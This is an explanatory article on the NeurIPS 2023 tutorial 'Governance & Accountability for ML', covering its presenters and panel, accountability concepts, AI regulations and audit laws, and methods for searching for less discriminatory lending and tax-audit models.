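# The NeurIPS 2023 tutorial on governance and accountability for machine learning

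## What the tutorial covered and who gave it

"Governance & Accountability for ML" was a tutorial at the 2023 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main yearly meetings of machine learning researchers. Emily Black, Hoda Heidari and Daniel Ho gave it in New Orleans on the morning of Monday 11 December 2023. It covered the rules and institutions that guide how people build and use machine learning systems, and who is responsible for the harm those systems cause.

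According to its abstract, *Governance & Accountability for ML* was meant to familiarise machine learning researchers with the main governance frameworks, policy proposals around the world, and the tools that researchers have built to help systems meet standards and regulations where the stakes for people are high. The presenters chose bias and unfairness as their concrete problem and planned to examine every stage of a system's development. They related this approach to disparate impact, a doctrine of American discrimination law, and to a set of notices in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had asked for public comment before drafting new rules.

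Carnegie Mellon University's *Governance and Accountability for Machine Learning* (2023) gives the programme, which fills two and a half hours:

| Part | Minutes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5 | Definitions of accountability and governance; compliance and enforcement as challenges unique to AI |
| Policy guidance and frameworks | 20 | Common principles and issues; major policy efforts and proposals |
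| Governance tools, practices and mechanisms | 25 | Guidelines and best practices; enforcement mechanisms |
| Case study | 40 | Searching for less discriminatory algorithmic systems |
| Conclusion | 10 | Calls to action for researchers; introduction of the panel |
| Panel discussion | 40 | Five experts and a moderator |
| Questions | 10 | |

The case study was as long as the panel and only five minutes shorter than the two surveys combined. Twenty minutes on the world's AI policy allows little more than an overview, but the case study left time to examine a single question in depth: how to find a model that does the same job with less discrimination. The published abstract and programme show which subjects the session covered, and the presenters' and panellists' own papers contain the detailed arguments on them.

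### Presenters and panel

Black was then an assistant professor of computer science at Barnard College; she moved to New York University in August 2024. She wrote her doctoral thesis on unfairness along the AI pipeline, then worked at Stanford's RegLab on the fairness of systems that select taxpayers for audit. Ho, a professor of law and political science, directs that lab. According to *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, his study with the US Treasury found that Black taxpayers receive audit notices at least 2.9 and perhaps 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. He also served on the committee that advised the White House's National AI Initiative Office. Heidari, at Carnegie Mellon, studies fairness and accountability in socially consequential uses of machine learning.

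Black's CV names two more co-organisers, Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon and Kit Rodolfa of Stanford. That autumn, all five had co-written *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023). They urged developers to trace an unfair result to its cause, at whatever stage of making the model it arose, instead of patching the output afterwards. The paper also discusses the search for less discriminatory models, the subject of the case study.

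The session was one of 14 tutorials that NeurIPS accepted from 54 proposals in 2023, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2023 Tutorials* (Gabriel, Wilson and Ghassemi, 2023). Tutorial chairs scored each proposal from 1 to 10, shortlisted those that averaged 5 or more, discussed their disagreements, and obtained a third review from another chair before deciding. Tutorials took place in person only, and each had to include a panel. Proposals without one tended to score low, as did those that leaned too heavily on the work of one speaker or panellist.

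Alex John London, who directs Carnegie Mellon's Center for Ethics and Policy, moderated. The panellists were:

- A. Feder Cooper, a machine learning researcher who works on reliable measurement and evaluation
- Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who writes on employment discrimination and on AI in the workplace
- Logan Koepke, a project director at Upturn, a Washington nonprofit concerned with technology and civil rights
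- Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla Foundation fellow who works on the auditing of algorithms
- Reva Schwartz, who led work on bias in AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency

The panellists were experts, but several have professional ties to the presenters. Kim and Koepke have written with Black about the law of less discriminatory algorithms, and Raji's CV lists a fellowship at RegLab, under Ho, to work on regulatory proposals for auditing. The university's page lists no panellist with a post at a company that builds or buys such systems, which is a gap for a session on what companies should have to do.

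### The basic terms, with a lender as the example

A lender might use a model to score every loan applicant and lend to those whose scores pass a cutoff.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes **governance** as the policies, standards and institutional arrangements that guide how people develop and oversee a system. For the lender, these include fair-lending law and the agency that enforces it. They also include internal rules, for example that a second team must approve a model before it goes live.

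**Accountability** is narrower. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, a person or body that can question it, judge it and possibly see it punished. Anyone who wants accountability must therefore specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. If the lender wrongfully refuses a loan, the executive who approved the model might be accountable to a regulator, a court, or the refused applicant with a lawyer. The circumstances would cover what the lender owes that forum, such as reasons for the refusal within a fixed time.

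By this definition, openness alone does not make a lender accountable, because it could publish its whole scoring formula and still owe nobody an answer. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) connects governance to accountability, which it says needs "clear governing structures that are enforced".

An **audit** compares how a system behaves with a stated expectation. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) classify audits in the usual way, by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system, as when a lender checks its own model. In a second-party audit, a business partner or someone the partner hires does the checking, typically to see whether the lender is keeping to a contract. An investor that buys the lender's loans might insist on one. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the checking, usually against standards fixed in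 advance. The labels can mislead, because some people call a consultant a third party even when the audited company picks and pays the consultant. Investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits, although they have uncovered some of the worst failures of algorithms.

The **machine learning pipeline** is the chain of choices from deciding whether to build a model through to monitoring it in use. Every step can change who gets a loan. The lender first has to turn "creditworthy" into something a computer can predict, such as whether a borrower will miss three payments within two years. It then gathers data, probably on past borrowers, who were all once approved for a loan. Its developers choose a type of model, train many versions, and keep the one that does best on a measure they chose. After launch, other staff check whether the model still behaves as expected.

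A **protected attribute** is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and the lender approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 42%. Such a gap can arise even if race isn't one of the model's inputs, because other data can act as a proxy for it. Under the doctrine of **disparate impact**, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful when it burdens a protected group more and lacks adequate justification.

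The example is close to a real case. In 2020 the consumer lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed on an investigation of Upstart's model, which used details of applicants' education, such as the name of their college. Black and colleagues recount that the investigation found a legally relevant difference in selection rate between Black and white applicants.

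### Why software makes accountability hard

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. These barriers come from how firms produce software and how institutions adopt it, so they aren't inevitable. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the list and found that machine learning had strengthened all four barriers.

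The problem of many hands is the plainest. In a software firm nobody makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and faults in hardware mix with faults in code. Machine learning involves even more people. If the lender's model turns away reliable borrowers from one district, an analyst may have chosen a poor target, or a data broker may have sold incomplete records. An engineer may have kept the version that was most accurate on average but happened to be worst for that district. The lender may also have started from a general-purpose model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, and they suggest audits at each stage instead of one at the end. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody kept records at each stage.

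Nissenbaum's "bugs" include errors in modelling and design as well as coding. Programmers used to describe them as natural hazards of any large system, often as a way to avoid blame. Better debugging tools later meant that some of these "inevitable" errors were negligence. The excuse has returned with statistical models, and it is stronger now because error really is part of the method. Developers distrust a model with 100% accuracy, since it has probably memorised its training data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. A lender with an equally accurate model can tell a wrongly refused applicant that the mistake was bound to fall on somebody. The statistics are sound, but they don't settle whether the lender is to blame, because people there chose the target and the data and decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable.

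Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it intends nothing. Modern versions of this excuse are more refined. When journalists reported bias in a risk-assessment tool used in criminal justice, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and pointed to one on which its tool showed no bias. The definitions are mathematically incompatible, but somebody still chose which one to satisfy.

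A firm can also blame chance. Developers usually shuffle the training examples, and changing the order alone can change how the model behaves, so a harmful result can look like bad luck. Cooper and colleagues also note that a firm can switch between this barrier and the previous one. If an applicant does not accept that the model is within its expected error rate, the firm can call her case a bug. If she does not accept that either, it can go back to the error rate.

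Ownership without liability concerns the law more than the technology. Software companies have pressed for strong property rights while disclaiming responsibility in their terms of use. Machine learning vendors do the same when they invoke trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out, or when they blame the user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A liable party compensates the victim, while an accountable one answers for what it did. Separating the two can be useful. Under strict liability, a party pays for certain harms even if nobody proves fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms that many people contributed to, since the cost then falls on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm rather than on whoever suffered it.

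They also find some hope in how the field responded to unfair discrimination. Researchers could have dismissed it as a bug or as an inherent property of statistical models, but the field came to expect developers to address it, and the barriers weakened a little. Black and colleagues are less positive about the results. They write that in practice the work is often reduced to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen fairness measure on a finished system. An expectation among researchers also does not yet oblige developers to answer to a forum, in Bovens's sense.

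This bears on compliance and enforcement, the two difficulties that the programme lists for its introduction. Compliance is hard even for a willing lender. So many people are involved that its own staff may be unable to say which choice produced the gap between 60% and 42%, and because the method inevitably makes some errors, they may not know how much error the law will tolerate. Less than four weeks before the tutorial, Stanford HAI published *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by Ho, Rodolfa, Raji and eight others. It warns that turning a principle such as fairness into a working rule is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and in some cases is not technically feasible. In *Designing ML Systems that can be Regulated*, a keynote abstract for a workshop at the same conference, Ghani (2023) put part of the blame on the profession, saying that its current norms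 and practices are not well suited to regulation.

Scapegoating and trade secrecy do the most damage to enforcement, which falls to outsiders. The regulator has to find out what the lender's model does before it can object to it. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in other fields, from company accounts to nursing homes, and found that every one gave auditors some way to get confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get it. Stanford HAI's brief describes a small number of self-interested private actors who know the risks, and legislators who depend on them for expertise. It recommends addressing this dependence first, through adverse event reports and third-party audits under government oversight, so that agencies can check what companies tell them without drastically expanding their own capacity.

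## Policy frameworks and governance tools, then and now

Carnegie Mellon University's programme lists only headings for the 45 minutes before the case study, with no laws or tools. The field can still be reconstructed from the laws and guidelines of that week, which are public, and from a long article Ho and Raji were then working on about how AI regulation could function in practice.

Nearly every proposal called for AI systems to be accurate, safe, fair, private and transparent. In the Stanford HAI brief, Ho, Raji and their co-authors objected that no system can always be all of these at once. For example, a lender has to know which applicants are Black to check whether its model treats them fairly, but privacy principles call for collecting as little personal data as possible. US federal agencies have run into the same conflict because they lacked the demographic data to carry out equity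 assessments required by law.

### Four frameworks

| Framework | Whom it binds | December 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; organisations may adopt it | Published that January | Still voluntary; under revision |
| EU AI Act | Those who supply or use AI systems in the EU | Provisional deal, a few days old | Law since August 2024, with duties that start in stages |
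| US executive order on AI | Federal agencies and developers of the most powerful models | Six weeks old | Revoked in January 2025 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Enforced since July | In force, with weak enforcement |

The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A lender that followed it would put someone in charge of the model, write down where the model would be used and whom it could hurt, test for those harms, and decide which to deal with first. The OECD's policy database entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), still lists the framework as non-binding. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate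 change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the references to diversity, equity and inclusion could affect the framework's guidance on bias, the tutorial's main example.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, which include credit scoring and hiring. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Act the weekend before the tutorial, so no final text existed at the time. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed that August. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

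In an order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told agencies to write standards and control their own use of AI, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) connects such reversals to a belief, widespread among policymakers since 2022, that a country becomes safer by removing oversight and winning the AI race, which he thinks is wrong. Federal policy on testing continues, but it has become voluntary and less visible. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

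### Documentation and disclosure

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the finished version of Ho and Raji's article, examines proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It considers whether complying with each would reduce the harm in question at a reasonable cost, and whether compliance is possible with current technology and agency staff. It finds serious problems with all four.

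The other governance tools rely on documentation. A **model card** is a short document that accompanies a model and lists its intended uses, test results and known limits, so that a buyer can compare it with other models. A **datasheet** does the same for a dataset. The lender's datasheet would record how the lender collected its loan histories and, if the author was careful, that they include only people the lender had approved.

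The developer decides what goes into these documents, and readers can rarely check it. Knowing what went into a model may also reveal little about how it behaves. Guha and colleagues cite Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on carefully selected scientific text. It made up false information much as models trained on unfiltered web pages did. They therefore prefer documents that report how a system performs, including how it performs for each group of people.

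**Disclosure** rules require organisations to publish information about their overall use of AI, a particular system, or a single decision. For single decisions, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. But researchers do not agree on what counts as a good explanation of a complex model's output, and individual explanations become very expensive for a platform that makes millions of predictions a day.

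Governments can find it hard even to list their own uses of AI. In 2020 an executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its face-scanning system until academics pointed out the omission. An earlier attempt by Stanford researchers to compile a similar inventory had taken about thirty students more than a year, partly because officials disagreed about what AI was.

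Guha and colleagues conclude from research on other industries that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Company accounts come close to meeting these conditions, since analysts explain them, investors can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue over false statements. But if a loan applicant learns that a lender's model makes many mistakes about people like her, the information helps only if another lender will take her application. Disclosure can even backfire. In several experiments, advisers who had revealed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable turning it down.

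### Registration and licensing

Under **registration**, developers give the government details of a model's design, size, training and data instead of publishing them. The regulator gains a database of who is building what. Most proposals would also ban the use of unregistered models.

Lawmakers first have to decide which models to include. Some proposals select models by the sector in which people use them, as the EU does. Others use size, the computing power used in training, or a test score; one proposed a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Such thresholds go out of date as small models improve, and companies can design around them. When the United States banned the export of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones just below the limit. The brief suggests a developer could similarly build several models under a computing threshold and combine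 their outputs. A model can also gain abilities after registration, when someone trains it further or connects it to other software.

Regulators then have to enforce the duty. Guha and colleagues cite the federal register of clinical trials, where almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Officials could have fined sponsors thousands of dollars a day for late reports, but they avoided punishing anyone.

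**Licensing** adds a requirement for government approval before the activity may begin. The applicant submits evidence, such as safety tests, and the regulator grants or refuses permission, which it can later withdraw. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something like this for medical devices and had approved 950 that use AI by August 2024. It is much harder to decide which tests a general-purpose model should have to pass because, unlike a medical device, it has no single defined purpose.

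Updates also make licensing difficult. Developers change models often, sometimes to fix a fault, and a licence that covers only one version would delay the fix. The FDA has tried to solve this by letting manufacturers describe limited future changes in advance, so that the original approval covers them. This does not extend to new groups of patients, although a model can become less accurate when used on people unlike those in its training data.

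Guha and colleagues are also suspicious of licensing's supporters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, and large companies can afford an application process that might keep smaller rivals out. Licensing isn't necessarily a bad idea, but this is a reason to examine who writes the criteria. Agencies would struggle to write them alone, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs take government jobs. Guha and colleagues therefore prefer giving more power to agencies that already know their sector over creating one new regulator for all AI.

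### Audits

An auditor reports on whether a system meets a standard. This requires access to the system and its data, and enough independence to report bad news. Internal auditors usually have the best access. Banks, for instance, have teams outside the business units that validate models before and during use. But the company controls what happens to the findings. Outside auditors can publish more freely but often have less access.

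AI has few technical standards. If a rule says only that a system must "not discriminate", each auditor has to choose a definition, but a rule that fixes one measure can miss other forms of bias. International bodies have worked on AI standards since 2017, but *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reports that no technical standards or certification regimes are widely adopted yet. Standards can take a long time to develop. The first standard for fingerprint matching appeared in 1986, 19 years after the US government began research on automating it.

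Even with a standard, auditors can disagree. In a study by Ho, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made their judgements more consistent. In other randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds rather than by the company they inspected. These results come from kitchens and factories, but they concern how inspectors make judgements and respond to who pays them, and there is little reason to expect people who audit AI to behave differently.

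Early audits of hiring software had predictable problems. HireVue, a large vendor, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it had restricted what the auditor examined and made readers sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report. Pymetrics, another vendor, brought in academics for what it called a cooperative audit. Kim, a member of the tutorial's panel, told a journalist that a neutral third party was a good direction for the industry, but Raji, another panelist, and her co-authors pointed out that Pymetrics had framed the questions.

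### What the available tools cover

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined the tools available to auditors. The team, which included Raji, interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 tools, from software packages to checklists. More than 180 of the tools help to set or manage standards, and more than 110 help to measure a model's performance. Only 13 or 14 support advocacy after an audit, and two help to communicate its results. (The paper's text and table give slightly different totals for most categories.) The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and searched in English, so the catalogue probably misses tools from elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between categories.

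Access to data was among the problems interviewees raised most. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one said. Companies offer some controlled access, but they decide what an auditor sees. Outsiders can gather data themselves, for example by running automated accounts or asking users to donate their records, but they risk retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using donated data to study its advertising. Interviewees also feared prosecution under a US computer crime law that has no clear exemption for public-interest audits.

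Many evaluation tools exist, but it is often unclear whether they work. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Heidari, searched the literature and found 226 tools. They labelled each tool by the people and stages of development it addressed, and recorded whether its creators reported any test of whether it was usable or effective. Only 82 (36%) did, even though a made-up case study counted as a test. Model cards, for example, qualified because of two hypothetical examples, and later research has found that their focus on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms. Outsiders may have since tested some of the remaining tools, but Kuehnert and colleagues doubt that busy companies look for such studies.

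Of the 82 tools with some validation, 78% address developers' work and fewer than 10% address the communities that a system affects. Just 17% deal with the first decision, whether the system is worth building. The lender could correct its model with a well-known fairness package and still treat applicants unequally, because staff may respond differently to the same score, as researchers found among workers who screened calls to a child abuse hotline. Two validated tools cover every stage: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft.

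### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first American laws to require audits of AI. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

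The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get its "impact ratio". If a tool passes 60% of white candidates and 42% of Black candidates to the next round, the ratio for Black candidates is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so that they can detect a problem affecting only one subgroup, such as Black women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate may have a claim under other discrimination law.

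Guha and colleagues recount that the city twice delayed enforcement, originally due in January 2023, because so many people asked what the audit had to contain. The auditor must not have worked for the employer or helped to build the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still chooses the auditor, and researchers who study auditor independence are most sceptical of this arrangement. The law's history adds to the doubts, because Pymetrics, which sold such tools, hired a political strategy firm to lobby for the bill.

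Nobody knows how many employers comply with the law, because nobody knows how many use a tool it covers. The city's rules cover only tools whose output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether its tool meets this definition. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition.

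The city's own checks were not much use either. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Candidates are also unlikely to complain if they never learn that software rejected them.

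### Audit duties for frontier developers

States have since begun regulating the companies that build the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the first two laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws include the incident reporting that Ho, Raji and their co-authors had recommended. The revenue test also avoids some of the problems with technical thresholds, since a company can split up a model more easily than it can hide its revenue.

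Illinois added a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the act, signed that July, as the first state law to require them. Finding the companies should be easier than in New York City, because they are few and well known. Judging their models will be harder. An auditor can compare a hiring tool's selection rates, but no similar formula covers a model that people use for thousands of tasks. The auditor will have to rely more on judgement, and the environmental trials suggest that this judgement will be less reliable if the developer pays the auditor.

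## How to search for a less discriminatory model

An audit can show a lender that its model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, but the lender still has to search for a model with a smaller gap. The tutorial's case study was about this search, and the organisers' paper on pipeline-aware fairness sets out a method for it.

Developers can make a model satisfy a fairness measure, such as equal selection rates, by altering the training data, adding a constraint during training, or adjusting the finished model's output, for instance by giving each group its own cutoff score. Black and colleagues object that these methods leave the cause of the disparity in place. If a lender's records understate many Black applicants' incomes, a lower cutoff for Black applicants would equalise the approval rates, but the model would still misclassify good and bad risks within the group.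 When the data are poor enough, enforcing a measure can make a model worse on that measure. A separate cutoff for each race may also be illegal, because American law restricts the use of race in such decisions.

In the pipeline-aware method, developers measure the gap, hypothesize which of their choices caused it, change that choice, retrain the model and measure again. They repeat this until the result is acceptable, and continue testing after launch. They need data on race to measure the gap and compare models, but the model never has to use it, which may avoid the legal problem.

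### Where a gap can come from

Developers first choose whether to build a model. Companies have sold systems for tasks that no model could perform, and no fairness correction can make those systems work. Developers then choose what to predict. One health care algorithm was supposed to identify the sickest patients for extra help, but it predicted their medical costs. Costs were related to illness differently in Black and white patients, so this choice added to racial disparities in care. Researchers discovered this by comparing costs with other signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions.

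Data collection can go wrong for mundane reasons. In Delhi, the police mapped the city inconsistently while building a crime prediction system because their licence for the mapping software had expired. Developers also often drop incomplete records when preparing data. This can change the mix of people the model learns from, and one study found that it had sizeable effects on fairness compared with filling in the missing values.

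During training, developers set how strongly to penalise a model's complexity, a technique called regularisation. In one set of experiments, these settings affected fairness more than any other settings, and stronger regularisation made models fairer. A developer who adjusts them for accuracy alone could miss a fairer model that is just as accurate. The developer may then test the model on a standard public dataset that does not represent the people it will be used to assess. Finally, people use the model's predictions to make decisions. In experiments, online workers who saw a model's predictions made less accurate decisions than the model alone, and responded to the predictions in racially biased ways.

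Forming a hypothesis is the hard step because there are so many possible causes. Black and colleagues tested this with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, the students formed teams, chose a field such as lending or child welfare, and had 30 minutes to describe a prediction task, a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

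Many answers were vague or did not fit together. The finance team wanted to predict "creditworthiness" without defining it, and blamed unequal lending on developers' biases. The child welfare team suggested that a tool harmed Black communities because it recorded only three racial categories, though this could not plausibly cause the harm. The team then proposed choosing the training examples at random. The exercise suggests that a lecture is not enough, but it was short and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how experienced engineers would do with a real model to experiment on.

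Research helps more with some stages of the pipeline than with others. Black and colleagues collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a specific stage. These concentrated on the modelling stage, especially on ways to correct a model. They found no tools to help developers see how their data preparation affects fairness, and no techniques for correcting bias that enters when people act on predictions. Researchers who study how people use computers had identified many of the problems, while a largely separate group developed the corrections.

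Black and colleagues put their survey into a public wiki and proposed accompanying **pipeline cards**, which record the choices made in building a model, unlike model cards, which describe the finished model. For example, a lender would write down why it chose missed payments as its target, then search the wiki for known problems with that kind of choice. The cards were still under development in 2023, and nobody had yet shown that they lead to fairer models.

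### Changing the target: the tax-audit study

The best evidence for looking beyond the model comes from work by two of the presenters. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn, Ho and colleagues, 2022) used 71,900 randomly selected audits from 2010 to 2014 to study how the US tax agency, the IRS, could choose whom to audit. In these audits, richer taxpayers misreported more often, and the richest tenth misreported the largest amounts. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than almost everyone else.

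The researchers trained models on these data and simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers whom each model ranked highest. The table shows their results for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Revenue is an annual estimate for the whole country.

| What the model predicts | Rule imposed | Revenue, $ billion | Audits that found no significant misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreporting | None | 3.05 | 3.5% |
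| Chance of misreporting | Same audit rate for every income group | 2.75 | 8.0% |
| Chance of misreporting | Same audit rate for misreporters in every income group | 0.69 | 12.4% |
| Chance of misreporting | Same audit rates for misreporters and for compliant taxpayers in every income group | 0.53 | 13.6% |
| Chance of misreporting | Audit rate never falls as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% |
| Amount misreported | None | 10.22 | 23.3% |

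The model that predicted the chance of misreporting was good at finding people who had made some error, but almost all the people it selected were lower-middle and middle earners, and it left out the top fifth. Standard fairness constraints reduced revenue, eliminating most of it in two cases, and still led to too few audits of high earners. Predicting the dollar amount of misreporting instead shifted audits towards high earners and more than tripled revenue, without any fairness rule.

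But nearly a quarter of these audits would have fallen on people who had done nothing significantly wrong. They would also have cost the IRS $500 million instead of $80 million, because audits of the richest tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the agency conducts by post. When the researchers capped spending at $125 million, the model that predicted amounts brought in only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the model that predicted the chance of misreporting. Predicting amounts helped only if the agency could afford the more expensive audits, so the budget was part of the cause in this case.

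### Many models, equally accurate

Developers may also find a fairer model without knowing what caused the gap. Training usually involves chance, so repeating it produces a different model. **Model multiplicity** is the existence of many models that perform equally well but decide individual cases differently.

Imagine two groups of 500 loan applicants. In group 1, 300 would repay, and in group 2, 250 would. The lender has trained two models:

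| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 1 | 300 (250 would repay) | 280 (240 would repay) |
| Approved in group 2 | 150 (all would repay) | 230 (190 would repay) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rates | 60% and 30% | 56% and 46% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Accuracy counts correct refusals as well as correct approvals. In group 1, model A correctly approves 250 people and refuses 150 of the 200 who would not repay, so it gets 400 out of 500 right. Both models get 400 right in each group, but model B has a far smaller gap. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model, and could pick model A without learning that model B was available.

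The lender might still object to model B. With model B it makes 430 good loans and 80 bad ones, compared with 400 good and 50 bad with model A. If a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, the 30 extra bad loans lose more than the 30 extra good ones bring in. Equal accuracy therefore guarantees equal profit only if lending to someone who defaults costs the same as rejecting someone who would have repaid.

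### How far the search can go

Companies have other reasons to resist. In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas proved four results that a company might use in its defence, and answered each one.

Once a model is in use, a critic can see who applied and construct a rule that looks better on every measure. The rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and the same share of each group among the new applicants. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates on the new, but be useless for anyone else. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a revised version of the paper, therefore proposes that an alternative should count only if it can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. To decide whether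 the lender did wrong, a court should rely on the data the lender had when it built the model. Comparing two models of the same type is fairly easy on this basis, but comparing a simple formula with a large neural network takes judgement.

Another limit is mathematical. If the groups repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model must have a gap in approval rates. In the example above, it would approve 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. This limit matters only when accuracy is nearly perfect. Such a model could equalise the rates by refusing 50 good borrowers in group 1, and it would still be 95% accurate. The limit therefore can't explain the lender's gap at 80% accuracy. However, this proves only that some set of decisions without a gap exists, and a model that has to work from application forms might not be able to find it.

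The search is also computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues showed that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But they found an efficient way to get as close as one likes to the best answer if the lender has full information about the population. Such an approximation is sufficient if the law ignores trivial improvements.

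The remaining limit is that an alternative can suit the lender and narrow the gap while leaving borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. Model B, for example, lends to 40 people in group 2 who will not repay, and a default can damage their finances for years. Laufer and colleagues reply that developers can add borrowers' welfare as a further condition. Developers need not know exactly how borrowers weigh a good loan against a default, because a model that is an improvement at both ends of a plausible range of weights is also an improvement everywhere in between.

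They tested a simple search by training 10,000 versions of each type of model. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 of these, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and checked it on another. On a dataset about income, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the sample average by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about 1 point or less for random forests. The chosen random forests were also slightly more useful than average, while the chosen logistic regression models were slightly less useful. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement. The model chosen there had the smallest gap on the second set of data only about 1% of the time, no better than a random pick from 100. A careful developer will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer, and a court should not treat this as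 proof of carelessness.

### When to stop

A lender could keep retraining forever, and critics of the idea have asked how much searching is enough. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) have the lender decide what it costs to train one more model and what a smaller gap is worth, then stop when the expected benefit no longer covers the cost.

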